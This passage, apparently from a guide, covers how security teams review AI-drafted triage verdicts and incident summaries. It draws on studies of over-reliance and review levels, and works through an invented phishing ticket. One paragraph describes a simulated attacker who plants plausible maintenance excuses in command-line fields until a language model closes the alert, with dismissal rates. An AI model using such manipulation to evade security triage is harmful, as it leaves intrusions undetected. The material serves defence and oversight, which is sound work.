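In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of mistyped or invented figures, such as one with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures that appeared in the table but belonged to a different year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors when they had to apply the rules on which emissions counted. Each percentage rests on a few tables, two of which were especially difficult. The pattern still fits the errors in incident summaries, where a reader can spot a misspelled hostname much more easily than a wrong claim about whether malware had run. Participants spent about as long on wrong figures as on right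 ones (54 seconds compared with 55), so the errors they missed don't seem to have made them hesitate.

Seeing the machine's answer also changes how people search for evidence. People tend to stay close to the first answer they receive (anchoring) and to favour information that agrees with what they already believe (confirmation bias). Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated which of two answers was right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI.

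After this research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any claim in the answer as support for its conclusion. A reviewer can easily make a similar mistake with an alert. Suppose a draft wrongly attributes a suspicious script to the IT department's update tool. The reviewer confirms that the company uses such a tool and that it runs scripts at night, and becomes more certain that the alert is harmless, even though neither fact shows that the tool ran this script.

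Ten other participants answered the questions using web searches, without an AI answer. They averaged 73% accuracy, about the same as those who had GPT-4's help. Two of the ten were more accurate than all 106 people in the main experiment, though two others did very badly. The group is too small to show that people do better alone. But twenty minutes of research should have given the assisted participants a better chance of correcting GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time.

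### Whether more explanation helps

An obvious way to help reviewers catch wrong conclusions is to show them how the AI reached them. AI agents can already display a trace, a record of their steps and stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of whether people can use traces to find errors. Each study had 12 participants, employees of a large technology company, and used an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

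In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once using the agent's ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one, and only three of the participants noticed. Another participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway, without checking. In a different task, a participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the cart in the browser contained only two.

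The second study compared three shorter displays of completed tasks. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. Many participants who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or was like what they would have done. Others were reassured because the display included evidence, even though the evidence didn't support the answer.

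A sensible procedure can still produce a wrong result. An agent may search the right logs in the right order but misread one timestamp, and a reviewer who checks only the outline of the investigation won't see the mistake.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary between people). Accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful, though a study with 12 participants can't rule out a modest gain. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. This misplaced confidence is a problem for sign-off because a reviewer who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague or open another log.

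According to Blanchard and colleagues, explanations alone can increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, whereas citing sources tends to reduce reliance on incorrect ones, probably because it makes checking easier. General warnings do little. In one study they reviewed, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. The disclaimer on the Meta agent's forum post was a similar general warning.

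The type of information reviewers see may matter more than the amount. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to check the accuracy of AI-written sentences with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. Participants relied on the fact-checker too much when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, but not when they saw only search results and quotations from sources. The researchers then used the AI's rating where its confidence was high and sent the rest of the sentences to people who had this evidence. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

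As participants gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and displays that pushed them towards the AI's conclusion made them less accurate. The AI had also chosen the evidence, so a reviewer in a SOC would still need to check the original record for anything the AI had left out.

Another option is to have the AI argue for both sides. In an earlier experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues gave half of them AI-written arguments for both possible answers before they questioned the model. These participants were more accurate than the others when the model's own answer was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. The result for wrong answers comes from an unplanned analysis. Across both groups, participants were right 71% of the time after consulting the model, which was right 75% of the time alone.

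Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. Triage is a decision task, so adding a reviewer to a capable AI system doesn't automatically make its verdicts more accurate.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

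Reviewers can avoid anchoring on a verdict if they look at the evidence and record their own judgement before reading it. Jain and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 and 2023 as evidence that making people think before they accept advice, for example by requiring an initial decision, can reduce over-reliance. The 2021 work, by Buçinca and colleagues, was about nutrition decisions. A review cited by Recchia and colleagues also lists delaying the AI's answer as a proposed remedy for confirmation bias. This is reasonable support, but it doesn't come from security work.

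The Microsoft trial offers some indirect evidence. Its control group judged the emails without AI advice, as reviewers would if they had to decide first, and recognised 83% of the attacks that Bono had paired with wrong benign verdicts. If the Aware group had recorded their answers before seeing the agent's, most of them would probably have disagreed with it on such an email, and their disagreement would have been on record even if some had later changed their minds.

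The control group also called 35% of the correctly labelled harmless emails malicious, about six or seven in each queue. A team would therefore have had to settle several false alarms for every attack that an early judgement exposed. Deciding first helps only if someone has time to investigate disagreements with the AI and the reviewer doesn't always defer to it.

In experiments by Recchia and colleagues, participants also gave an estimate before seeing the AI's answer, and still became more confident in wrong answers. But in the first experiment, their initial estimates were right only 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. An analyst who has read the original alert and can say why it looks suspicious may be harder to sway, although none of these studies tested this.

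The reviewer therefore needs to see the evidence and record a judgement with a reason before seeing the AI's verdict. In the Microsoft trial, the verdict appeared directly above the buttons for the analyst's answer. On a screen like that, telling reviewers to decide first works only if they ignore the verdict in front of them, so the software should hide it until they have recorded an answer.

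## Choosing which drafts to check and how closely

Recording a judgement before opening the AI's verdict takes time, and a SOC that required it for every draft would soon have a long queue of unsigned drafts. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for software built around AI agents, warns that review quality can also fall when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. A team therefore has to decide beforehand which drafts its reviewers should check and how closely.

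The usual advice is to decide according to an action's consequences. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology company Dariel, told IT-Online that an AI system can take limited, easily undone actions, such as isolating one laptop, with little or no approval. It should have less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, affect more systems or change who has access to what. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends approval by several AI agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a human as well when the stakes are high. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the guidance's examples of serious errors, which include resetting systems and deleting critical records.

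Approval by several agents can stop some bad actions, but it isn't verification, since they may all misread the same log.

### Four levels of checking

The levels below are a working proposal, not an official standard. The level for each draft depends on how easily the team can reverse the proposed step, how many systems or people it affects, how familiar the case is, and whether the draft proposes to close, contain or publish.

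| Level | Typical drafts | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sample | Closing a familiar, low-risk alert, such as a reported newsletter; an internal note on a routine case | A reviewer judges a random sample without seeing the AI's verdicts. The rest go through within fixed limits. |
| 2. Key fact | Closing an alert on an ordinary machine; isolating one laptop | A reviewer finds the fact on which the draft depends in the original log, and confirms the target of any action. |
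| 3. Full | Closing an alert on a critical system or an administrator's account; containing several machines; a summary for managers | A reviewer compares every claim with the incident record and looks for evidence the draft leaves out. For a recommendation, the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the verdict. |
| 4. Two people | Wiping a machine; stopping a service that customers use; notifying a regulator | Everything in level 3, plus a second reviewer who did not work on the case and the approval of whoever owns the service or statement. |

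A draft's level depends on its most serious feature. Isolating the finance employee's laptop is level 2, but disabling the whole finance team's accounts on payday is level 3, even though an administrator could restore them in minutes. At level 1, nobody signs the individual drafts, so the person who set the limits is accountable for them.

Anyone can reopen a closed ticket, but in practice nobody will unless something else draws attention to the case. A benign verdict on a critical system therefore belongs at level 3, alongside actions that look much more drastic.

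An unfamiliar case should move up a level because models make more mistakes on attacks they have not seen. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large technology company's systems and trained a small language model to sort their alerts. The model wrongly closed 11% of alerts about familiar attack types and 36% of alerts about types left out of its training. Reviewers can't always tell that an attack is new, but they can ask whether the team has handled a similar case and whether the software or log source is new to the team.

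Some attacks move too fast for a person to approve each response first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build, defend and test software, proposes comparing the time available for a decision with the time a competent reviewer needs. If there isn't enough time, the action should run within limits set in advance instead of waiting for approval. For a level 2 isolation, software might confirm that the target is an ordinary laptop and not on a list of protected machines before the isolation takes effect. A person then checks the evidence. This is safe only if the team can undo the action, and a July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to make sure they can reverse AI-driven actions where necessary.

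### When a check pays for itself

A simple calculation can show whether a level requires too much checking or too little. Let *p* be the probability that a draft is wrong and *L* the loss that catching the error would avoid. If nobody checks the draft, the expected loss is *p·L*.

A check costs reviewer time *r* and delay *w*, whether or not the draft is wrong. The reviewer catches a wrong draft with probability *d*, the catch rate, so an expected loss of *p·(1−d)·L* remains. The reviewer also rejects a correct draft with probability *f*, the false alarm rate, and each of these rejections costs *F*, such as the time a colleague spends settling the disagreement. The expected cost with a check is therefore

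*r + w + p·(1−d)·L + (1−p)·f·F*

Checking pays when this is less than *p·L*. Subtracting *p·(1−d)·L* from both sides gives the rule:

***p·d·L > r + w + (1−p)·f·F***

The left side is the loss a check can be expected to prevent, and the right side is what the check costs. All the amounts must be in the same unit, such as money or hours of staff time. Solving for *p* gives the error rate above which checking is worthwhile:

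*p > (r + w + f·F) / (d·L + f·F)*

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, apply a similar rule to a program that predicts whether a river is too warm for salmon. In their illustration, the loss from missing a warm day is 100 times the burden of an expert review, and the loss from a false alarm is three times that burden. With a perfect reviewer and no delay, the threshold is *r/L*, so a prediction that the river is safe deserves review if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, while a prediction of danger deserves it only above 33%. Similarly, a benign verdict can need checking at an error rate that would be acceptable for a malicious one, as long as acting on a wrong malicious verdict does little harm, which isn't the case when the action is isolating a payment server.

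When reviewers can't check every draft that passes the threshold, they should start with those where the expected saving is largest. Each review then saves less than the one before.

The hardest number to find is *p* for a particular draft. The model's stated confidence may be useless. Every model Canale fine-tuned output 90% confidence for every answer. A more elaborate risk score may not help either. Yu and colleagues combined six warning signs into a score that ranked the program's errors slightly better than its own confidence did, but the simple confidence rule still imposed a smaller burden, equivalent to 0.42 reviews a day compared with 0.57. A team can usually do better by counting past errors for each type of alert.

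The program in the salmon study also treated any day unlike its training data as having at least a 50% chance of error. On ten other stretches of river, this rule sent every day to a reviewer. That was the cheapest policy on eight of them, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. A SOC that calls every case unfamiliar would have the same difficulty, because its reviewers make mistakes and have limited time.

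### A worked example from the phishing trial

The values for *d* and *f* come from Microsoft's trial, in which only some analysts saw an AI agent's verdicts on emails. If 5% of 1,000 benign verdicts are wrong, there are 50 missed attacks and 950 harmless emails.

| | No review | Verdict visible | Control group's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, of 50 | 0 | 27 | 42 |
| False alarms, of 950 | 0 | 133 | 332 |
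| Correct final decisions, of 1,000 | 950 | 844 | about 660 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the groups also saw their emails in different orders.

The last row shows that a human check does not always make decisions more accurate. Yu and colleagues show that review raises accuracy only if the reviewers are right more often than the machine on the cases they receive. Here the machine is right 95% of the time and the reviewers 84% or 66%. Review can still be worthwhile, but only because a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm.

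The trial also provides a rough estimate of *r*. Bono reports an average time per harmless email of 1.8 in the group that saw verdicts and 2.4 in the control group. The table gives the unit as seconds, but nobody could open and judge 25 emails in under a minute, so the unit is almost certainly minutes. At those rates, reading 1,000 emails would take 30 hours with the verdicts visible and 40 without.

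Suppose a colleague needs 15 minutes to settle each false alarm, always gets it right, and the delay does no harm. The false alarms add 33 hours with visible verdicts and 83 hours at the control group's rates, bringing the totals to about 63 and 123 hours. Visible-verdict review then takes 2.3 hours for each attack caught. Moving to the control group's rates catches about 15 more attacks but takes another 60 hours, or 4.1 hours for each additional attack.

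Those two figures are the break-even points in the first row below. The other rows repeat the calculation for lower error rates.

| Benign verdicts that are wrong | No review is cheapest if a missed attack costs less than | Review at the control group's rates is cheapest if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 2.7% | 4.4 hours | 7.8 hours |
| 1% | 12 hours | 21 hours |
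| 0.1% | 120 hours | 215 hours |

Between the two figures, reviewing with the verdict visible takes the least time overall, including time lost to missed attacks. The time lost per missed attack is an average that includes the many phishing emails that do no harm because the recipient never clicks. The results also depend heavily on *F*. If each false alarm took an hour to settle, the break-even points at a 5% error rate would rise to about 6 and 14 hours.

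### Whether anyone should review benign verdicts

Bono argues that nobody should review emails that were not flagged as malicious, because doing so adds little protection and takes a lot of time. Analysts who saw only the flagged emails would have found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group, and 83% of that gain came from no longer reading the rest.

The argument about time is strong, but the argument about protection is weaker because analysts who saw a wrong benign verdict still caught the attack 54% of the time. If the agent misses a fifth of attacks and analysts close its benign verdicts without review, they catch 70% of all attacks. Reviewing those cases with the verdicts visible would raise this to about 81%, by a rough calculation from the trial's rates.

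Analysts working without AI caught 79% of attacks. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates that the unreviewed system's rate was 4 percentage points lower, and treats this as no loss because the difference isn't statistically significant. But the paper gives 3 points as an example of an acceptable difference, and the trial was too small to rule out a larger one.

Much of the disagreement is about how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. The trial counted a missed attack as four points and a false alarm as one. On that scoring, visible-verdict review of the 1,000 emails gains 108 points and loses 133, so Bono's policy does better even before counting analysts' time. Review becomes worthwhile, before counting time, when a missed attack is about five times as bad as a false alarm, and the control group's rates become preferable at about 14 times. Four to one may be reasonable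 for a stolen password that the company resets the same morning, but it is far too low for an email that lets an intruder into the payroll system.

The error rate matters just as much, but the trial provides little evidence of what it is. The 5% figure reflects the experiment's queues, in which a fifth of the emails were malicious. In Microsoft's random sample, about 12% were malicious, so an agent with similar accuracy would be wrong in about 2.7% of its benign verdicts. The agent made no mistakes on the 82 harmless emails in that sample, but 82 emails are too few to show that errors are rare. An agent that was wrong in 2% of its benign verdicts would still have about a one-in-five chance of getting 82 in a row right.

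Blind review of a random sample is the best choice when a team doesn't know its error rate or expects it to change. At a 5% error rate, a sample of 100 benign verdicts would contain about five errors, and reviewers who caught errors at the control group's rates would find about four. Reviewing a sample protects against few attacks directly, but finding four errors is a clear reason to stop closing such alerts unseen. But a small sample can't show that errors are very rare, because at a 1% error rate, more than a third of samples of 100 would contain no errors.

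Better checking would be preferable to either option. If reviewers could combine the control group's catch rate with the lower false alarm rate of those who saw verdicts, reviewing all 1,000 emails would take about 1.8 hours per attack caught, even at the slower reading speed. The trial doesn't show that anyone can do this, so it is a target for training and checking procedures, not a reason to expect review to be worth the time now.

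A team can also restrict which verdicts go unreviewed. In Canale's simulation, language models that could close any alert removed about 90% of the false positives, but left 31–44% of the detected attacks with no alert. Canale then added a fixed policy that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model, Gemini 4, close others only when it was at least 90% confident. Over three simulated periods, the detection system found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts whatever the model decided. The model left at least one alert open for each of the other 25, but it closed every alert for four attacks across three later periods.

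Attackers can raise the error rate. Canale let a simulated attacker write text into fields such as command lines, see the verdict and try again. The successful texts were plausible excuses, such as a ticket number for routine maintenance. Among attacks that the models had not already dismissed, a smaller Gemini model dismissed 56% within eight attempts, and Gemini 4 dismissed 17% within four. A benign verdict that depends on text an attacker could have written shouldn't stay at level 1, even if the past record for that type of alert is very good.

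### Letting the AI contain attacks by itself

Delay does little harm when the question is whether to close a harmless email. When the draft proposes containment, *w* can be the largest downside of the check, because the intruder keeps working during the delay.

Canale compared human review with automatic containment on 73 simulated attacks. Under one policy, a human reviewed every alert after a delay typical of working hours. Under the other, the system isolated the affected machine or account as soon as the model classified an alert as malicious with at least 80% confidence. It closed alerts that the model classified as benign and sent the rest to a human.

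| | Human reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was much faster than human review but stopped only about half as many attacks. The medians cover different sets of attacks, so the 20-minute gap isn't the time saved on any particular attack. Human review needed only about seven extra reviews for each additional attack contained, but the simulation had roughly 49 attacks a day in a company of 200 people. Attacks are much rarer in a real company, so reviewers would read far more alerts for each one. Canale also specifies a delay for the human reviewer but no error rate, so the results may overstate how well human review works.

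The automatic system took 16 containment actions a day, two of which hit legitimate activity, such as an engineer working on an incident. A stricter version that required 95% confidence took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful. Slankamenac suggested to IT-Online that a business might accept 1–2% of automatic actions being wrong if staff could reverse them by hand. The simulated rate was about 13%, and requiring 95% confidence lowered it only to about 9%.

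The speed came from acting at once on malicious verdicts, but the system missed some attacks because it also closed alerts it judged benign. A team could let the AI isolate ordinary laptops immediately, with a person checking soon afterwards, and still require a person to review an alert on anything important before the AI closes it. Canale did not test this combination, but recommends automatic action only in a narrow set of cases where confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage.

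## Checking an incident summary

A summary for managers is a level 3 draft, so its reviewer compares every claim with the incident record and looks for evidence the draft leaves out. The steps below, like the four levels, are a working proposal. Research in security and medicine supports several steps, but not the whole sequence.

### Reading the record before the draft

Before reading the draft, the reviewer opens the ticket and briefly notes the trigger, the cause, the actions people took, the impact and the current status. Someone who reads the draft first tends to look for evidence that supports it, as people did when they researched GPT-4's wrong answers.

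The following ticket is invented. All times are on 14 May.

| Entry | Time | Author | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:12 | Monitoring system | Sign-in to J. Moreno's account (accounts payable) from an address new to the company |
| 2 | 09:20 | Lee, analyst | Someone at the same address created a rule in Moreno's mailbox at 09:15. It forwards mail containing "invoice" to an outside mailbox. |
| 3 | 09:31 | Lee | Asked service desk to disable Moreno's account |
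| 4 | 09:48 | Okafor, service desk | Disabled Moreno's account and ended its sessions |
| 5 | 10:05 | Lee | Phoned Moreno. On 13 May she typed her password into a login page linked from an email. The page was a fake. |
| 6 | 10:20 | Lee | Mail log, 09:12 to 09:48: the rule forwarded three messages, the first at 09:22 |
| 7 | 10:34 | Lee | Sign-in log, 13–14 May: same address signed in to T. Brandt's account at 09:40. Asked service desk to disable it. |
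| 8 | 10:50 | Okafor | Deleted the forwarding rule |
| 9 | 11:15 | Lee | Asked storage team for the shared drive's access log. Nothing yet. Ticket stays open. |

The reviewer might note an unfamiliar sign-in as the trigger and a password entered on a fake page as the probable cause. The service desk has disabled one account and deleted the rule. At least three messages went outside the organization. The ticket is open, and no one has confirmed that Brandt's account is disabled.

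A reviewer can read all of a ticket with nine entries. If there are several hundred, the reviewer can either read them all or start with those that contain an action, a finding or a change of status. The quicker approach is reasonable if the reviewer also reads the latest entries in full, since they may overturn earlier ones.

An earlier summary or handover note cannot replace the entries, even if a person wrote it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) checked 98 clinicians' medical notes against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The standard was strict, because a good short note leaves some things out on purpose, but many of the discrepancies were plain errors.

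If the five notes are missing, or repeat the draft's phrases, the reviewer probably read the draft first.

### Splitting the draft into claims

Only now does the reviewer open the AI draft, which is also invented:

> On 14 May, an attacker signed in to J. Moreno's account, probably with a password she had entered on a fake login page the day before. Analyst Lee disabled the account at 09:31, before the attacker's forwarding rule had sent any mail outside the company. There is no evidence that the attacker opened files on the shared drive. The service desk has since deleted the rule, and the ticket remains open.

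A sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one, so the reviewer separates the claims and labels each as observed, inferred, action taken, impact or status. The label determines what evidence to look for. An observed fact needs a log line or an alert. An inference needs the facts behind it and a word such as "probably". An action needs an entry by whoever carried it out, because a request doesn't show that anyone acted on it. A claim about impact needs a search of the affected system, and a claim about status needs the latest relevant entry.

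Labelling also exposes guesses that the AI has restated as facts. In the notes that Fox and colleagues audited, a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. If the AI had left out "probably" in the first sentence above, it would have made the same kind of mistake.

The reviewer needs to check every claim in a level 3 summary. For a routine internal note, the reviewer can check only the claims that would change what somebody does if they were false, usually those about actions, impact and status. A single tick beside a sentence containing three claims suggests that nobody split the draft into separate claims.

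### Tracing each claim to an entry

| Claim | Label | Entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone signed in to Moreno's account on 14 May | Observed | 1 | Correct |
| That person was an attacker | Inferred | 1, 2, 5 | Well supported |
| The password probably came from the fake page | Inferred | 5 | Correct, with "probably" |
| Lee disabled the account at 09:31 | Action | 3, 4 | Wrong. Lee asked at 09:31, and Okafor disabled it at 09:48. |
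| The attacker created a forwarding rule | Inferred | 2 | Well supported |
| The rule had sent no mail by then | Impact | 6 | Wrong. It sent its first message at 09:22. |
| There is no evidence that the attacker opened files | Impact | 9 | Misleading. Nobody has seen the log. |
| The service desk deleted the rule | Action | 8 | Correct |
| The ticket remains open | Status | 9 | Correct |

For each claim, the reviewer compares the actor, time, order, negation and severity with the ticket entry. Checking only that "Lee" and "09:31" appear in the ticket would miss the error, which is in how the draft connects them.

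Times need care because an entry often describes something that happened earlier. Lee wrote about the forwarding rule at 09:20, but the attacker created it at 09:15. Logs from different systems may also use different time zones. To check the order, the reviewer can put the events on a single timeline, which here shows that the first message went out before Lee asked for help. Negation often depends on small words such as "not", "before" and "failed". To check severity, the reviewer compares words such as "limited" or "critical" with the systems and people named in the ticket.

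Similar mistakes occur in other fields. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) lists errors in AI-drafted documents for drug regulators, including mixing up onsets of 7 and 11 hours, and mixing up an increase and a decrease. Someone reading quickly could easily miss either one.

When a claim has no matching entry, the reviewer asks where it came from. An analyst exposed the invented web address this way in the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied. Analysts there were unwilling to rely on the assistant's text even when it was correct, and one repeated its searches by hand. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of the source page for each lookup. Analysts kept at least some of these screenshots in 95 of the next 105 tickets.

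The screenshots were useful evidence because the lookup software captured them, and the text-only model could not have made them up. But the model chose what to look up. When it wrongly reported malware on a university computer, it had also looked up that malware's fingerprint in a public database. A genuine screenshot of that result would have proved that the malware exists, but not that it was on the computer.

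A reviewer can rely on an analyst's ticket entry for most claims about what that analyst did. For a claim about impact that will be shared outside the SOC, the reviewer should open the original log, since the analyst could have misread it. A reference to "the ticket" with no entry number suggests that nobody traced the claim.

### Looking for what the draft leaves out

The claim table has no row for Brandt's account because the draft doesn't mention it. To find omissions, the reviewer has to look in the draft for each of the five notes, and then for each entry. Entry 7, the most urgent fact in the ticket, is missing from the draft. The reviewer should phone the service desk before doing anything else, because the attacker may still be using the account.

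When a reviewer decides whether a fact belongs in the summary or can stay in the ticket, its effect on the reader's next decision is a better guide than its technical interest. Managers don't need to know that Lee telephoned Moreno, but they do need to know about a second account because it would change what they do.

People find it difficult to spot omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and roughly the same share of factual errors. If a reviewer only changed sentences already in the draft, they may not have looked for omissions.

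### Checking statements of absence

The statement "There is no evidence that the attacker opened files on the shared drive" is true when nobody has looked, but a manager would take it to mean that someone searched and found nothing. Rapid7 (2015), a security company, pointed out that "no evidence" can describe anything from a careful search of plentiful data to an organisation that collects no useful data.

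The phrase also appears in public statements. In 2018 the recruitment software company PageUp announced the result of an investigation under the title *Forensic Expert confirms no specific evidence of data taken*. The attacker had installed tools that could take data, but the investigators found "no specific evidence" that any was taken. They had examined "all available" forensic evidence, which could mean a complete set of logs or almost none.

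To check such a statement, the reviewer finds out which log would contain the activity, whether it was recording at the time, what period someone searched and what they searched for. For example, a claim of "no evidence of misuse" of a leaked access key requires a search of the key's usage log from the moment it leaked until someone revoked it. A search that starts at the time of the alert could miss days of use. In the invented ticket, Lee correctly searched the sign-in log from 13 May, when Moreno gave away her password.

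Entry 6 has a gap, however. Lee searched the mail log only up to 09:48, but the rule stayed in place until 10:50, and a forwarding rule can keep working after its owner's account is disabled. The reviewer therefore can't confirm that only three messages left the company.

Sometimes the log doesn't exist. According to IBM's *Identifying exfiltrated data part 1*, an organisation can see who opened particular files on Windows systems if it has set up an audit policy to record this. Without one, a search for opened files may find nothing even if the attacker opened some. IBM also advises keeping logs for at least 90 days. *Logs missing in 42% cyberattacks; small business most vulnerable* (Dissent, 2023) reports that the security company Sophos found logs missing in 42% of the attacks it analysed, in a report that drew on 232 of its own incident response cases. Companies that call in outside responders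 may keep worse logs than others, but the figure is high enough that a reviewer should never assume a log exists.

An AI system's search can be narrower than its draft suggests. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a fixed library of queries over the logs and gives the results to a language model. When the only source was alerts from an intrusion detection tool, the system did not identify the user involved, because those alerts contain no sign-in records. The researchers also note that new kinds of attack need new queries. A draft from such a system can report no sign of an attack because none of its queries would have found it.

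The wording should match what somebody actually searched:

| State of the evidence | Wording a reviewer can sign |
|---|---|
| The log is complete and a search found nothing | The shared drive's access log for 13–14 May has no activity by this account. |
| The log covers only part of the period | The log for 14 May has no activity by this account. We have no log for 13 May. |
| The log exists but nobody has searched it | We have not yet checked whether the attacker opened files. |
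| There is no log | We cannot tell whether the attacker opened files, because the drive does not record access. |

Good logs can support a firm statement that something did not happen. Dark Reading's *How network logging mitigates legal risk* describes how a lawyer can use network logs to show that personal data did not leave a client's systems after a ransomware attack. Without those logs, the client may have to pay for a forensic examination that yields only circumstantial evidence.

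The reviewer can run the missing search now or sign with the answer marked as unknown, depending on whether somebody needs the answer before the search can finish. If "no evidence" appears in a signed summary with no log or dates beside it, this check probably didn't happen.

### Correcting the draft and signing it

The reviewer can now edit the draft or write a new one. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts tended either to keep nearly all of the AI draft or to rewrite much of it. Of 108 closing reports, 59 were at least 95% similar to the draft, while 28 were less than 75% similar. A report written from scratch scored about 50% on the same scale. The study did not measure whether the analysts chose well.

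Editing makes sense when the errors are separate and the draft has the right subject. If the cause, the sequence of events or the current status is wrong, the remaining sentences probably depend on the mistake, and a rewrite is safer. It may not take much longer, since editing saved Google's analysts only about a minute on average. The invented draft needs a rewrite because it describes one compromised account when there are apparently two:

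> An attacker signed in to J. Moreno's account on 14 May and apparently also to T. Brandt's. Brandt's account may still be active. At 10:34, analyst Lee asked the service desk to disable it, but the ticket has no confirmation. The attacker probably got into Moreno's account with a password she had entered on a fake login page the day before. The service desk disabled Moreno's account at 09:48. By then, a forwarding rule in her mailbox had sent three messages to an outside mailbox. We do not know whether it sent more before the service desk deleted the rule at 10:50, or whether the attacker opened files on the shared drive. The ticket remains open.

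This version is longer and less reassuring, so a reviewer may want to remove the unknowns. Analysts in the university SOC deleted the AI's stated uncertainty from 26 of the 108 tickets, and their local knowledge probably justified some of these deletions. A reviewer who deletes "possibly" should add the fact that settles the question to the ticket, so the next reader can check it.

The reviewer then signs the summary and attaches the entry numbers for its claims. If the ticket has open questions but the signed summary has none, someone skipped marking the unknowns.

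### What a model can check beforehand

A second AI system could do some of this work before a person starts. The most relevant test is in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026), where three Panasonic researchers asked whether models can judge SOC reports as experienced practitioners do.

The researchers first built a checklist. They collected 35 public guidelines on incident handling, selected 13, and extracted what a report should contain. They then interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organisations about what separates good reports from bad ones. Three practitioners reviewed the draft checklist, and an item stayed if at least two found it useful. Two experienced people then tried the checklist on ten real reports. They agreed on whether a report satisfied an item for a little over 60% of the items, so even experts using the same checklist often disagree.

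The finished checklist has nearly 60 questions in three groups. One group concerns the decisions a reader has to make, with questions such as whether the report justifies its severity rating and gives specific next steps. Another covers the technical account, including the root cause, the source and the systems involved. The third covers the investigation, including whether anyone examined related alerts from the same period and whether each observation has sourced evidence. Okada and colleagues expect reviewers to answer only the questions relevant to each report. Several are useful for finding omissions, particularly the question of whether the event is still going on.

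In the test, models scored 50 reports, 40 real and 10 AI-written imitations, on 10 to 15 items each, using a five-point scale. The researchers compared the results with practitioners' average scores using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In their full method, the model scored each item directly, broke it into specific points to check in that report, and combined the two judgements. The correlation ranged from 0.38 for the weakest of six models to 0.66 for the best, GPT-4.1 mini. Okada and colleagues regard about 0.6 as fairly acceptable.

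Most of that agreement came from the checklist rather than the elaborate method. GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.65 when it simply scored each item. The full method narrowed the typical gap between its scores and the practitioners' from 1.24 points to 0.89, still nearly a full point on a five-point scale. Newer models may do better.

In another test, the researchers planted defects in 44 good reports. Some reports kept their conclusion but lost the reasons for it, while others lacked proper verification, context about the site or concrete next steps. The full method identified the defect clearly in 29 reports, partly in nine and not at all in six. The paper's figure of 86.4% includes the partial successes. Simple scoring identified the defect clearly in only 16 reports. There is no false alarm rate for this test, and one practitioner complained that the full method sometimes made too much of minor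 issues.

The larger limitation is that the models received only the reports, not the logs or tickets behind them. "Analyst Lee disabled the account at 09:31" gives a specific action, a name and a time, so it could score well on such a checklist even if it were false. All 40 real reports also concluded that the alert was benign, so the test provides little evidence about reports of actual intrusions.

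A model given both the ticket and the draft can compare them. Fox and colleagues measured how well this works in medicine. They created pairs of notes that differed by one error and gave eight versions of a model-based checker the transcript and the notes. When the error was an addition or alteration, the checkers scored the faulty note below the correct one in about 79–94% of pairs. When it was an omission, they did so in only 50–63% of pairs, and guessing would achieve 50%.

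They did better when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, much as a human reviewer does with the five notes. One version caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of the correct ones, while another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. Both were less reliable when the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. For example, an incident summary might describe only one account but close by saying that "both accounts are disabled".

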